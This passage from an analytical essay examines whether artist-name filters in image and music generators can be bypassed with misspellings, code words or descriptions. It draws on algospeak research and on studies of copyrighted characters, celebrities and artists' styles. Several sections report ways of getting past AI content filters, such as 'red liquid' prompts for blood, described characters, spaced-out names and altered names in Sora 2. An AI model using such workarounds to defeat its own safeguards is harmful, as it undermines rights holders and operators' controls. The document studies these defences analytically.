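Misspellings and code words only work if the intended readers recognise them. If nobody thinks of searching for "Llennon", the song is hidden from Napster's users as well as from its filter. Napster made this argument to the court, predicting that users would eventually have to change the names so much that nobody would share the files.

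In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026), Fillies, Robertson and Hancock tried to measure this trade-off. "Algospeak" is wording people use to avoid automated moderation, such as "seggs" for "sex" on TikTok. The researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each in seven ways, including misspelling, code words and paraphrase. They made five versions of each alteration, changing more words each time, which gave 700 altered sentences. Seven language models then judged whether each sentence contained misinformation and, in a separate test, tried to restore the original words.

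Misspelling worked badly against these models. GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, still flagged more than 80% of the sentences at the highest level of misspelling. Getting half of the sentences past it took an average of 2.7 code words, compared with 4.4 paraphrased words. But when a sentence contained just one code word, the model recovered the original word only 40% of the time, and it did about as badly with paraphrases.

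The test used language models in place of human readers, who might do better if they already knew the code. It also counted a word as understood only if the model restored it almost exactly, so a clear paraphrase could count as a failure. The misspelling result is more useful here because it suggests that a language model told to refuse named artists will recognise most misspellings. The oldest way round a name filter may therefore be disappearing.

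Code words work better when a community already shares them. On Sina Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, some users wrote "crown prince" to mean Xi Jinping. In *Tweeting Under Pressure* (2013), Chen, Zhang and Wilson followed 280,250 users for 44 days and identified 37 popular topics. In the two topics that Weibo censored most heavily, 63% to 97% of posts and comments contained substitute words, depending on the group of users. Substitutes were rare in moderately censored topics.

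Only about 9% of these users switched between the original word and a substitute. Most chose one when they joined the discussion and stuck with it, and people who joined a heavily censored topic usually chose the substitute. They could copy a substitute that others were already using. Some may have copied it for fun. Most of the data came from comments, and the researchers saw no sign that Weibo censored those, so avoiding censorship can't have been everyone's reason.

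Similarly, when Instagram stopped returning search results for tags that promoted eating disorders, such as #proana, users moved to spellings like #proanaa. *Thyghgapp* (Chancellor and colleagues, 2016) examined pro-eating-disorder communities after the restrictions, using 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. Posts under the new spellings discussed self-harm, isolation and suicide more often than posts from the wider community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn’t Help* (2016).

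Georgia Tech's headline also said that banning words makes the problem worse. This comparison alone can't establish that, because the people who learned the new tags may already have been more unwell. But it does suggest that the filter failed to stop some of the people Instagram most needed to reach. Chancellor proposed leaving the tags searchable and showing links to organisations that could help.

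### How far a list can grow

A company can add each new spelling to the list. In *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media*, Daniel Klug, who co-wrote one of the first academic studies of algospeak, explains that TikTok soon learns to recognize a spelling such as "B00BS". Users then move on to other codes, or to images and gestures. The company is always a little behind, but each addition causes it few problems as long as hardly anyone uses the new spelling innocently.

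Many Chinese words sound alike, so users can replace a censored word with another that has the same sound. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) estimated that banning the likely sound-alikes of 422 censored terms would wrongly block about 20 million Weibo posts a day, or a fifth of the site's daily total.

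The researchers also reposted 608 censored messages, both in their original form and with sound-alikes. Among the messages that Weibo later removed, the altered ones lasted an average of 3.9 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for the originals. But after 48 hours, Weibo had censored about the same share of each. The sound-alikes got past the automatic check, and human censors probably caught them later. The accounts were new and had no followers, and many of the messages were about old news, so the censors may have been less strict than usual. Even so, the experiment shows that a system that includes human checks can remain effective when its word filter is easy to evade.

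### When people simply describe what they mean

One of the most heavily censored topics in Chen and colleagues' data was a story about Xi Jinping and a Beijing taxi driver. Some users replaced the driver's name, Guo Lixin, with "Beijing taxi driver". At first the name and the phrase were roughly equally common. About ten hours after Weibo began to censor posts containing the name, the phrase became far more common. The researchers warn that this was a single case and that something else could have caused the change.

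Weibo could have put "Beijing taxi driver" on its list, but that would also have blocked posts about every other taxi driver in the city. Unlike a misspelling, the phrase was already ordinary language. But only readers who had heard the news story would have known which driver the post was about.

*Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) reports that, after the period of altered tags, some Instagram users began to avoid hashtags and other written clues that would link their posts to eating disorders. A text filter cannot detect a picture posted without such clues.

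Descriptions are even more useful with image generators, because only the model has to interpret them. The testers who got pictures of blood from DALL·E 3 by asking for "red liquid" didn't need a news story or an agreed code. OpenAI wrote that such visual synonyms "point to a weakness of input classifiers". A filter could block "red liquid" too, but that would also stop people who used the phrase to ask for wine, paint or tomato soup.

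OpenAI's finding is stronger evidence than another blocklist failure would be, because its input classifiers were trained models that could consider more than single words. OpenAI also had the opposite problem when it tried to label pictures as safe or unsafe by classifying their prompts. Some of the labels were wrong because a prompt that looked unsafe could still produce a harmless picture. The wording of a prompt is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the picture will be safe.

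Research on jailbreaks, deliberate attempts to get a model to break its rules, has repeatedly found that reworded requests can pass word-level filters on image generators. Much of this research concerns nudity and violence, so it is good evidence about the filters but weak evidence about imitating artists' styles, because it is much easier to judge whether a picture contains blood than whether it captures somebody's style.

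The three methods therefore work differently against an image generator than they did on social media. Rutkowski's fans could agree to call him "the castle man", but that would be useless unless the generator had learned the nickname from captions. A misspelt name has to get past the filter and still be something the text encoder can connect to the artist. A description avoids both problems, and it is the normal way to request an image. Descriptions would have been little use on Napster, where searches matched the words in file names, so "slow piano song about world peace" wouldn't have found "Imagine".

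The user also doesn't have to worry about losing an audience. Someone who describes a misty castle sees the result within seconds and can change the wording until it looks right, while someone who posts a coded message on Weibo may never learn how many readers missed the point.

Blood, however, is easy to describe without naming it, because viewers can recognise it mostly by its colour and the fact that it is liquid. A painter's style may depend on dozens of habits that are hard to put into words, and a short prompt could leave out the ones that matter. Visual synonyms show that a description can produce an image when a filter blocks the usual word, but a description may reproduce a painter's style less accurately than it reproduces blood.

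### How many people persist?

Defenders of name filters can accept all this and reply that most people won't bother to get around them. Their best evidence comes from Napster. Users downloaded 2.79 billion songs in February 2001, before the court-ordered filter. The total fell to 1.59 billion in April, according to CBS News' *Webnoize Says Napster Use Drops* (2001), and to 360 million in May, according to MacTech's *Court order deeply cuts Napster*. That is a fall of 87% in three months. The average user shared 220 songs before the filter took effect and 21 in May. Pew Research Center's spot checks showed a smaller but still large drop, from between 180 and 200 songs in January to between 70 and 80 in March and April.

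The number of people using Napster fell much less. ClickZ's *Napster Users Fan Out in Search of File-Swapping Apps* reports that monthly home users in 14 countries fell from 26.4 million in February to 18.3 million in June, while the time they spent on it fell by 65%. Many people evidently kept opening the program but found less that they wanted.

The filter probably achieved less than these numbers suggest. Downloads were unusually high in February because people expected the court to close Napster. Some users also moved to services such as Gnutella, which had no central index to filter, so copying didn't fall as much as Napster's traffic. Similarly, a filter in ChatGPT may lead some users to switch to an open model that has none.

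More importantly, an artist-name filter will probably deter a smaller share of people than Napster's filter did, because Napster's cut off the supply of songs. A person who wanted "Imagine" needed somebody else to have shared it under a name that was easy to guess, and persistence couldn't bring back a file that others had stopped offering. Someone who is refused a Rutkowski castle doesn't depend on other users. The generator can still paint castles, so the person only has to reword the request.

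Weibo is evidence for the other side, since substitute words took over the most censored discussions. But the researchers deliberately chose people who were active in political discussions and cared about the subject. Someone who wants a picture for a birthday card may give up after one refusal. Nobody seems to have published figures for *r*, the share of refused image-generator users who try again with a description, so its value is still a guess.

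Whatever that share is now, it could rise as users pass descriptions around. Most Weibo users copied their substitute words, and the photographer's admirer on OpenAI's forum got a sample prompt from another member. A user who would never have analysed an artist's use of shadow can paste in someone else's description of it. When Napster's staff found a misspelling such as "Llennon", they could add it to their list. If OpenAI's staff found that description, they would have to decide whether to block ordinary terms such as "deep shadows".

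## Characters, celebrities and logos: named and described requests compared

Researchers have rarely tested how well a description replaces a painter's name, but they have often run this test with cartoon characters, superheroes, celebrities and company logos. These subjects are easier to study because people mostly agree on whether a picture shows, for example, Nintendo's video game character Mario. A researcher can ask for him by name, then by description, and count how often he appears in each case.

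### How ordinary words lead to a character

A generator learns from the other words in a caption just as it learns from a name. Captions for pictures of Mario probably contain "video game" or "plumber" as well as his name. If most of the video-game plumbers in the training data are Mario, then he is the best prediction for "video game plumber", although a person could imagine many others.

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "indirect anchoring" for words or descriptions that lead a model to a particular character without naming the character. The researchers found that the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario, so a user could generate him without meaning to.

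Generators similarly produce ordinary objects that the prompt doesn't name. In *Orthogonal Negative Guidance in Attention Feature Space for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ko, Park and colleagues (2026) give the example of the prompt "A bathroom", which often produces a bathtub.

To find the strongest anchors, He and colleagues had the language model GPT-4 list 50 words connected with each character, then ranked them. One ranking used the generator's own text encoder, which turns the name C and a candidate word w into two lists of numbers, g(C) and g(w). Each list can be pictured as an arrow, and cosine similarity measures how closely the two arrows point in the same direction:

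similarity = g(C) · g(w) / (‖g(C)‖ ‖g(w)‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the arrows makes the score depend only on their directions. The score is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A word with a high score gives the generator numbers similar to the name's.

The other main ranking used co-occurrence, the number of captions that contain both the name and the word. The researchers counted captions in LAION and also tried three large text-only collections. Words ranked by the LAION counts usually produced the most characters. This fits the explanation above, because the generators learned from captions.

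Whole descriptions also worked better when they were more similar to the character's name. The researchers had GPT-4 write 100 descriptions of each character and ranked them by the cosine similarity between the encoder's embeddings of the description and the name. The top-ranked descriptions produced 24 of the 50 characters (26 according to the paper's appendix), and the bottom-ranked ones still produced 16.

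### Names against descriptions, 2024 and 2025

Luxi He and colleagues did most of their tests on Playground v2.5, an open image generator, with 50 well-known characters including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu. They used GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can interpret images, to judge whether each picture showed a copyrighted character. Prompting with names produced about 60% of the characters, and prompting with 60-word descriptions produced about 48%. Five words chosen for how often they appear with a character's name in image captions worked almost as well as a full description, and 20 such words worked better than the description.

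The 48% figure may be slightly high. It represents 24 of 50 characters, the same result as for the top-ranked descriptions, but another run reported in the appendix produced 21. In that run, a list of 50 keywords produced about 30 characters, as many as the names did.

Other researchers tested the same 50 characters, and descriptions produced fewer of them. In *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024) used three open models. Names produced 56% to 83% of the characters, depending on the model, while 50-word descriptions produced about 27%. In *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting*, Sarna, Li and von Gablenz (2025) of the reinsurance company Munich Re had people judge the pictures. Names produced 66% to 78% of the characters, and ten keywords produced 12%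 to 38%.

The quality of the descriptions probably explains some of the variation. The description of Mario that GPT-4 wrote for Chiba-Okabe and Su gives him a blue cap instead of a red one, an error that a user who wanted Mario would have corrected. Other descriptions almost give the name away. Batman's includes a "bat-inspired costume", and Munich Re's keywords for the superhero Black Panther included Wakanda, the fictional country he rules. Descriptions of a painter's traits seldom contain such obvious hints.

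The generator matters at least as much. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, tested six of the world's most famous characters and had five people judge the pictures. Naming the character worked almost every time, while describing it worked between 6% and 100% of the time, depending on the character and the model. Descriptions of Mario succeeded about 10% of the time on Stable Diffusion XL and 95% on Midjourney. The researchers had to keep their descriptions short for the Stable Diffusion models, which may explain some of the gap.

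Tests of OpenAI's DALL·E 3 are closer to what users face when a service filters names. He and colleagues found that it blocked requests containing characters' names but produced some of the same characters from descriptions. Wang and colleagues measured how often this happened when using DALL·E 3 through ChatGPT. Their descriptions produced Mario 35% of the time and Spider-Man 83% of the time, with an average of 56% across six characters. In Microsoft's Designer, which used the same generator, the average was 73%. These figures are rough because there were only 20 pictures per character, but they show that DALL·E 3's name filter did not reliably keep the characters out.

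### Why misspelt names mostly failed

Napster's users could find a song labelled "John Llennon" because people recognised the name. A misspelt name works in an image prompt only if the generator can match it to the right name, and in 2024 generators often couldn't. When He and colleagues replaced one random letter in each of 50 characters' names, Playground produced 8 of the characters. With three letters replaced, it produced one.

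Misspelt names often produced pictures that didn't even show the right kind of thing. The researchers scored whether each picture kept a character's general traits, such as Mickey being a cartoon mouse. The average score fell from 0.74 with correct names to 0.33 with three wrong letters. Adding irrelevant words such as "dancing" to a correctly spelt name made little difference.

So a misspelling that got past the filter would often have failed in the generator. This protection may be weakening, because 404 Media's *OpenAI Can’t Fix Sora’s Copyright Infringement Problem* reports that Sora 2, a newer OpenAI system that generates video, refused some names but still produced the content from altered names and descriptions.

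A generator paired with a capable language model may be able to infer the name the user meant, but a company could give its filter the same ability.

### Rewriting the prompt

He and colleagues also tested prompt rewriting, imitating OpenAI's method by giving GPT-4 an adapted version of the instructions that users had extracted from ChatGPT. The instructions told GPT-4 to describe a different character, with a different colour, hairstyle or other defining feature.

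GPT-4 didn't always follow its instructions. Given the word "Mario", it removed the name but added indirect anchors, describing a middle-aged man of Italian descent with a bushy moustache, a red cap, a red shirt and blue overalls. Chiba-Okabe and Su likewise found that "Italian plumber" was strongly associated with Mario.

Prompt rewriting alone cut the number of characters detected from about 30 to 14. The failures seem to have come partly from words left in the prompts that are associated with the characters. Rewritten prompts that still produced the character contained an average of 0.67 of its five strongest caption words, compared with 0.39 for those that didn't. A rewriter therefore has to remove words that look harmless on their own, and it may be unable to identify which ones a particular generator associates with a character.

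### Steering away from a name

A negative prompt is text that tells the generator what to steer away from. It takes the place of the empty caption that generators normally compare with the user's prompt. At each step, the generator uses this combination of predictions:

w · ε_θ(xₜ, t, prompt) + (1 − w) · ε_θ(xₜ, t, negative prompt)

Here w sets the strength of the guidance. With the common setting of 7.5, the first prediction is weighted by 7.5 and the second by −6.5. If the negative prompt is "Mario", the generator moves towards the user's request and away from whatever it would have drawn for Mario.

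Negative prompts didn't work well when the user's prompt still contained the character's name. The best ones that He and colleagues tried, which combined the name with five or ten related keywords, cut the number of characters detected from about 30 to 21. Rewriting the user's prompt and adding the ten-keyword negative prompt cut it to about 4, and most pictures still had the general traits the user wanted. Three other open image generators ended up with between 2 and 5 characters, while a video generator still produced 11.

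Negative prompts also helped when the user described the character. In tests by He and colleagues, putting the character's name in the negative prompt cut the number of characters detected from 21 to about 10. When Chiba-Okabe and Su combined negative prompts with rewriting, descriptions produced 1.4% to 2.6% of the characters, down from about 27%.

Chiba-Okabe and Su then had their system make 20 pictures from slightly different rewritten prompts and return the one that was, on average, most similar to the rest. The idea is that a request for a moustached character will produce many different men, so the few who look like Mario will stand out and are unlikely to be returned. On two of the three models this eliminated the characters, and on the third it left 2%. The method takes much more computing, and the picture may lose details that the user asked for.

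These results depend on putting the right name in the negative prompt, and both sets of researchers supplied it. A company would need a system that could work out whom a description referred to, by judging the meaning of the request as well as looking for names. He and colleagues thought this was feasible because a language model could tell descriptions of copyrighted characters from ordinary prompts with 95% accuracy.

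A negative prompt is much less effective when it lists every protected name than when it names only the character detected in a first picture. Wang and colleagues tested both on Stable Diffusion XL, using descriptions of Spider-Man. Without any defence, 77% of the pictures showed him. Listing all the protected names cut this to 43%, while naming only the detected character cut it to 6%. They were protecting only a handful of characters, and a list of thousands of artists would probably work even worse.

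Negative prompts have other problems. At Munich Re, they sometimes removed the subject and left only a background. Ko and colleagues found that, with the newer generator Flux, the standard method often failed to remove unwanted objects or damaged the picture. In their test, people accepted 36% of the standard method's pictures as free of the object and faithful to the prompt, compared with 71% for the researchers' improved version. According to *VSF* (2025), the standard method also does not work with many fast generators, which make a picture in one to eight steps and use only the prediction from the user's prompt.

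### Fourteen systems in March 2026

Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and a short list of famous characters. A broader and more recent test comes from Sony AI, a research division of Sony, which owns valuable entertainment properties. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) tested 14 systems in March 2026. Three were open models that they ran themselves, and eleven were commercial services from Amazon, Google, OpenAI, Runway and Stability AI.

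The researchers chose 201 subjects: celebrities, superheroes and villains, other comic and cartoon characters, video-game characters, and company logos. They included Western and Asian subjects and tried to include less famous ones. Each subject had nine prompts, for a total of 1,809. Three contained the name, and two of those also had a description. The other six didn't contain the name. Two of these had a description of about 30 words, two had a description of about 60 words, and two had a list of up to 50 keywords. A small language model, Llama 3.1-8B, wrote the descriptions and keywords.

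A request could end in a refusal, a picture with recognisable protected content, or a picture without it. The occurrence rate is the share of all requests that end in a picture with such content, so refusals lower it. Across all systems and prompts, the refusal rate averaged 12% and the occurrence rate averaged 34%.

Runway's Gen-4 Image and Amazon's Nova Canvas and Titan Image G2 had strong name filters, or something with a similar effect. They refused about 80% of requests that contained a name. Most of the named requests they accepted were for logos, and they refused nearly all of those for characters and celebrities. Adding a description to the name didn't help users avoid a refusal. The open models refused nothing, and Stability AI's services refused only about 1% of all requests.

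When a request described the subject without naming it, the average refusal rate was 7% to 8% across the three types of description. The occurrence rate was 27% to 28%, compared with about 50% for named requests. Descriptions of 60 words worked no better than those of 30.

The occurrence rate understates how often a description works when the system returns a picture, because it also counts refused requests. On average, systems refused about 7.5 of every 100 described requests and returned pictures for the other 92.5. About 27.5 of those pictures, or roughly 30%, had recognisable content. For named requests, the overall average implies that systems refused about 21%, so roughly 63% of the pictures they returned had recognisable content. By this measure, a description was about half as effective as a name.

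The average conceals large differences between subjects. For the 60-word descriptions, the results were as follows, with the last column calculated from the other two:

| Subject | Refused | Recognisable content, share of requests | Recognisable content, share of returned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 15% | 48% | 56% |
| Company logos | 2% | 31% | 32% |
| Video-game characters | 8% | 28% | 30% |
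| Other comic and cartoon characters | 9% | 27% | 30% |
| Celebrities | 6% | 8% | 9% |

A writer can describe a superhero's costume piece by piece, but descriptions of celebrities tend to fit many people. Daniel Craig's description lists short dark hair, blue eyes, a strong jaw and stubble. Hoag and colleagues think such generic wording may explain the low rate for celebrities, but they also say developers may have removed celebrities from the training data or altered their faces in the finished pictures.

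These rates can replace the invented value of *s*, the success rate of descriptions, in the earlier formula 1 − *r* × *s*. If half of the refused users tried once more, a name filter would prevent about 76% of the superhero pictures and 96% of the celebrity pictures. It would prevent fewer if determined users tried more than once.

The strict systems also differed from each other. Gen-4 Image refused almost every named superhero but only 18% of the 60-word descriptions of superheroes and villains, and 43% of the descriptions produced recognisable content, as one would expect from a system that relies mainly on names. Titan Image G2 refused 66% of the same descriptions, which reduced the share producing recognisable content to 17%. Its generator seems to have been no less likely to draw superheroes, since half of the pictures it did return had recognisable content. Amazon must have been checking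 more than names, but Titan's error messages don't show whether it was checking the prompt or the finished picture.

### How far to trust the Sony figures

Hoag and colleagues used an AI model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, to judge the pictures. In a check on 14,809 labelled images, it was right only 67.7% of the time. The reported scores imply that it flagged about 86% of the images that contained the subject and about 48% of those that didn't.

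The detector was probably more accurate than that in the main test, where it flagged only 9% of the pictures made from descriptions of celebrities. The figure could hardly have been so low if the detector had wrongly flagged half of all innocent pictures. Some of its apparent errors may also have been correct, because people had labelled each image according to whether it contained one particular subject, while the detector looked for any recognisable character, celebrity or logo.

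In the main test, the detector could count a picture as recognisable content even if a description of Wonder Woman produced Supergirl, or a portrait included a Nike logo. The share of pictures that showed the subject described could therefore be considerably lower than 27% to 28%.

Other flaws may push the results in the opposite direction. Llama 3.1-8B gave Wonder Woman golden hair in one description and put the bite on the wrong side of the Apple logo. A fan would make fewer mistakes and could revise the prompt after seeing the first picture. The detector may also have failed to recognize less famous subjects, which could partly explain why the occurrence rate was 1.7 times as high for popular subjects as for less popular ones.

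The comparison between named and described requests is more reliable than either rate alone, because the same detector judged both. It also agrees with the earlier studies, including those with human judges, in which descriptions usually produced the characters less often than names did, but still too often for a name filter to keep them out. These results do not show how often a description reproduces an artist's style, which Hoag and colleagues did not test.

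### From characters to styles

The mechanism should also work for painters. Captions that name Greg Rutkowski probably also mention castles, dragons and fantasy art, so those words may lead a generator towards his paintings even without his name. ChatGPT used to replace a painter's name with three adjectives, a movement and a medium, which looks a lot like GPT-4's rewriting of "Mario". Both replace the name with words that often appear alongside it.

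But a character is a single object with a name, and a few features can be enough to identify it. Hardly anyone except Mario combines a bushy moustache with a red cap and blue overalls. A company can therefore write rules about what counts as a given character, although people may disagree about where to draw the line. *Towards Generalized Inner Guardrail for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, the 2026 paper that introduces *InGuard*, includes a test in which systems should block Doraemon, a blue robot cat from Japanese comics, but allow "a round blue robot animal without ears".

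Copyright lawyers can distinguish even between versions of the same character. The copyright on the original Mickey Mouse, who had no gloves, had expired, as He and colleagues mention, but the familiar version with white gloves was still protected when they wrote. Rutkowski's paintings have no single distinguishing detail like the gloves. His style consists of many traits that he shares with other fantasy painters, so a description of it may well produce a mixture of their styles.

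The celebrity results suggest that a description can fail even when its subject has a clear identity. Daniel Craig's face belongs to one person, but ordinary words don't pick it out. Van Gogh's swirling skies and strong yellows and blues may be easier to describe, like a superhero's costume. A painter's subtle way of drawing faces may be harder to describe, like a celebrity's face. If so, name filters would protect some artists much better than others, but measuring the difference would require tests on artists' styles.

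The defences may not carry over well to artists' styles either. Putting "Greg Rutkowski" in a negative prompt would probably steer the picture away from mist, castles and warm light, even if the user wanted them. Returning the most generic of 20 pictures would be worse, because it would remove distinctive features whether or not they came from a living artist.

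## How much of an artist's style a description recovers

Su and colleagues found that adding an artist's name to a prompt changed SDXL's pictures less when the prompt was long, and two other open models showed the same pattern. But their similarity scores compare generated pictures with each other, not with the artist's own work, so they don't show whether a long enough description can replace the name.

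The long prompts, which came from Midjourney users, didn't describe the artists either. One asked for a zodiac cat in the style of Alphonse Mucha, as a realistic 3D render, and the researchers replaced Mucha's name with those of other artists. The two pictures may have been similar because the 3D render hid the artist's style in both, or because both showed the same cat.

A second measurement supports this reading. Su and colleagues also compared the pictures made with a name to the average of the artist's real works, and for all three models the longer prompts took the pictures further from the artist:

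| Model | With and without the name, simple prompts | With and without the name, long prompts | Named picture and real works, simple prompts | Named picture and real works, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.520 | 0.643 | 0.590 | 0.527 |
| SDXL | 0.571 | 0.738 | 0.570 | 0.476 |
| PixArt-Σ | 0.632 | 0.816 | 0.522 | 0.441 |

To find out how much a description recovers, we need three pictures of the same subject: one from a plain prompt, one from a prompt that describes the artist's style, and one from a prompt that names the artist. Let *B*, *D* and *N* be their average similarities to the artist's real works. The share of the name's effect that the description recovers is then

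(*D* − *B*) / (*N* − *B*)

This is 0 if the description has no effect and 1 if it works as well as the name. Su and colleagues measured *N* but not *B* or *D*. Nobody seems to have published all three for a sizeable group of painters, so the evidence comes from music and a few smaller tests on pictures.

### A direct test with two musicians

Nagarajan and Dong (2025), in *The Name-Free Gap*, made this three-way comparison with MusicGen-small, an open model that generates music from text. They chose Billie Eilish, a pop singer, and Ludovico Einaudi, who composes piano music. GPT-5 wrote a plain prompt for each artist and five sets of three short descriptors, which could not include names, brands or lyrics. The plain prompt for Eilish asked for a moody pop track with subtle electronic textures and minimal percussion. The one for Einaudi asked for an instrumental track with gentle dynamics and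 a melodic progression. The researchers then added one set of descriptors at a time:

| Set | Billie Eilish | Ludovico Einaudi |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | breathy lead timbre, sub-bass pulses, dry room reverb | solo piano texture, repetitive arpeggios, classical reverb |
| 2 | close-mic lead timbre, sparse percussion, intimate mix space | delicate piano timbre, string ensemble pad, intimate mix |
| 3 | airy lead timbre, 808 bass tones, slow sparse groove | flowing piano lead, simple chord texture, warm acoustic space |
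| 4 | soft lead texture, detuned analog pad, minor-key low tempo | lyrical piano melody, soft dynamics, contemplative tempo |
| 5 | delicate lead timbre, distorted bass texture, syncopated glitch rhythm | expressive piano tone, minimalist patterns, gentle sustain |

For each artist they generated ten clips from the plain prompt, ten from the plain prompt plus the name, and ten from each set of descriptors, which makes 70 clips of 15 seconds. They used the same ten random seeds throughout. They compared the clips with 15 short excerpts from the artist's recordings, using two audio encoders, VGGish and CLAP. One measure, Fréchet Audio Distance, compares the generated clips as a group with the excerpts as a group. The other finds the excerpt closest to each clip. If *g* is the embedding of a clip and *r*₁ to *r*₁₅ are those of the excerpts, the distance is

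d(*g*) = min over *j* of [1 − *g* · *r*ⱼ / (‖*g*‖ ‖*r*ⱼ‖)]

On the group measure, using the artist's name brought the music closest to the artist in both cases, and the descriptors closed what Nagarajan and Dong call a substantial portion of the gap. They published the scores as charts and did not give a percentage. On the other measure, in one of the comparisons for Eilish, the descriptors did best and her name did slightly worse than the plain prompt. Each artist's descriptors also suited that artist better than the other one.

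The descriptors clearly had an effect, but some of it may have little to do with the artist. All five of Einaudi's sets mention the piano and his plain prompt doesn't, so part of the improvement could come from getting the right instrument. Trying his descriptors on Eilish can't rule this out, because almost any description of quiet piano music would fit Einaudi better than her. A harder test would try them on another composer of quiet piano music.

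For Eilish, GPT-5 had instructions to avoid descriptors that required realistic singing, so the test mostly left out her voice, which is probably what listeners recognise first. The study also had no listening test. It is good evidence that three short phrases can move the music towards an artist, but not that people would recognise the artist in the result.

### The prompts in the music lawsuits

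In June 2024, the major record companies sued Suno and Udio, commercial services that generate whole songs. Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, said at the time that it didn't allow prompts that referred to specific artists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Major record labels sue AI companies for allegedly stealing copyrighted music* (2024). The record companies had found that they could instead describe the artist and give a recording's decade, topic and genre, as 404 Media's *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued* reports. One prompt asked for 1950s rock and roll, 12-bar blues and an "energetic male vocalist". Suno returned a song that allegedly had the distinctive chorus rhythm of Chuck Berry's "Johnny B. Goode" and the same melodic shape on the words "go, Johnny, go, go".

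However, the companies had also given Suno the song's lyrics, according to Crowell & Moring's *Copyright Law's Nuances Pose Challenges to AI Music Suits*. Lyrics identify a song almost as well as its title does, so it's impossible to tell how much the description contributed.

Other prompts were closer to disguised names. Lewis Silkin's *AI & the music industry* (2024) gives the example "my tempting 1964 girl smokey sing hitsville soul pop", which the companies entered into Udio with lyrics by The Temptations. The prompt contains most of the band's name, the title "My Girl", the first name of Smokey Robinson, who co-wrote the song, and the nickname of Motown's headquarters. *Music Industry Sues AI Startups* reports that the companies prompted for Mariah Carey by putting spaces between the letters of her name and adding a description.

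Manatt's *Major Labels File Suit Against AI Music Start-Ups for Unlicensed Training* explains that the record companies wanted to show that Suno and Udio had trained on their recordings. They therefore looked for songs that matched particular recordings, rather than trying to measure imitation of style. They also chose which results to present, so their examples don't show how often the systems produced such matches.

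Some of the cases have since ended in licensing deals. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025, according to Law360's *UMG Recordings, Inc. et al v. Uncharted Labs, Inc. et al*. Universal and Warner have settled with Udio, but Sony has not settled and has filed a second suit against it, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again*. Universal and Sony are still suing Suno and filed an amended complaint in August 2026 (UMG Recordings, *First Amended Complaint*).

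A newer lawsuit suggests that Suno may now be turning names into descriptions. In September 2026, the musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery alleged that people could type a musician's name into Suno and get an imitation. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Jason Isbell and David Lowery are suing Suno in a class action*, entering the name of Lowery's band, Camper Van Beethoven, produced a song that Suno labelled as quirky late-1980s alternative rock, with occasional accordion and fiddle. If Suno wrote that label first and generated the song from it, its system works much like ChatGPT's three-adjective rule, but Suno may equally have written the label afterwards.

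### Can plain words single out a painter?

A description can recover a painter's style only if ordinary words distinguish that painter from others. Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) tested this on about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists. They had CLIP label each painting with terms from a list of 260, such as "simple colors" and "oil painting", as described in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Most terms fit many artists, but combinations of terms fit fewer. For example, Salomon van Ruysdael was the only artist in the collection whose works repeatedly combined boats, Dutch influences and a smooth texture.

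The researchers then tested their program on sets of paintings that it hadn't used to find these combinations. It identified the right artist 61.6% of the time, and the right artist was among its first five guesses 82.5% of the time. Plain words therefore hold quite a lot of information about who painted something.

Generating a picture from such words is harder than recognising a painter with them. The program could search many paintings by each artist for a rare combination, whereas a generator gets one combination and has to fill in everything else. A prompt for boats, Dutch influences and a smooth texture would therefore probably produce an average Dutch river scene. Van Ruysdael's combination is also unique only among these 372 artists. When three people checked whether a term fitted a painting, all three gave the same answer only 51% of the time.

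Early models often failed to imitate an artist's style even when the prompt named the artist. Moayeri and colleagues prompted three of these models with the titles of paintings and the artists' names. A separate classifier recognised 89.3% of the artists from their real works but only 20.2% from the generated ones.

*Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (Casper, Guo and colleagues, 2023) had reported a much higher figure. The researchers used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to imitate 70 living digital artists, and CLIP matched 81.0% of the pictures to the right name, compared with 8.6% when they used random names. The figure was probably higher partly because Stable Diffusion 1.5 also used CLIP to interpret the names, so CLIP could match a picture to the right name even if it didn't look much like the artist's work. But when the researchers compared the pictures with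 a real work by each artist, they still found a significant resemblance for 63 of the 70.

### When a style score misleads

Researchers usually judge generated pictures with a style similarity score. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, developed a widely used one called CSD. They trained an image encoder on about 512,000 pictures with tags for artists, media and movements, so that pictures with a tag in common got similar embeddings. The usual score for a new picture is its average cosine similarity to a set of the artist's works. If every embedding has length 1, *x* is the embedding of the new picture, and *A* is the set of embeddings of the artist's works, this is

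s(*x*, *A*) = (1 / |*A*|) × Σ *x* · *a*, summed over every *a* in *A*

Somepalli and colleagues looked at pictures for 96 artists and suggested that a score below 0.5 means the style is absent and a score above 0.8 strongly indicates that it is present.

In *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, Frochte (2026) tested whether a high style similarity score identifies a particular artist. Frochte collected 1,645 public-domain works by 89 artists and calculated how similar each artist's works were to each other and to the other artists' works. For 20 of the 89, the works were typically more similar to another artist's works than to each other. For instance, the median similarity was 0.289 among Isaac Levitan's works, but 0.319 between his works and those of Ivan Shishkin, who also painted Russian forests in the nineteenth century.

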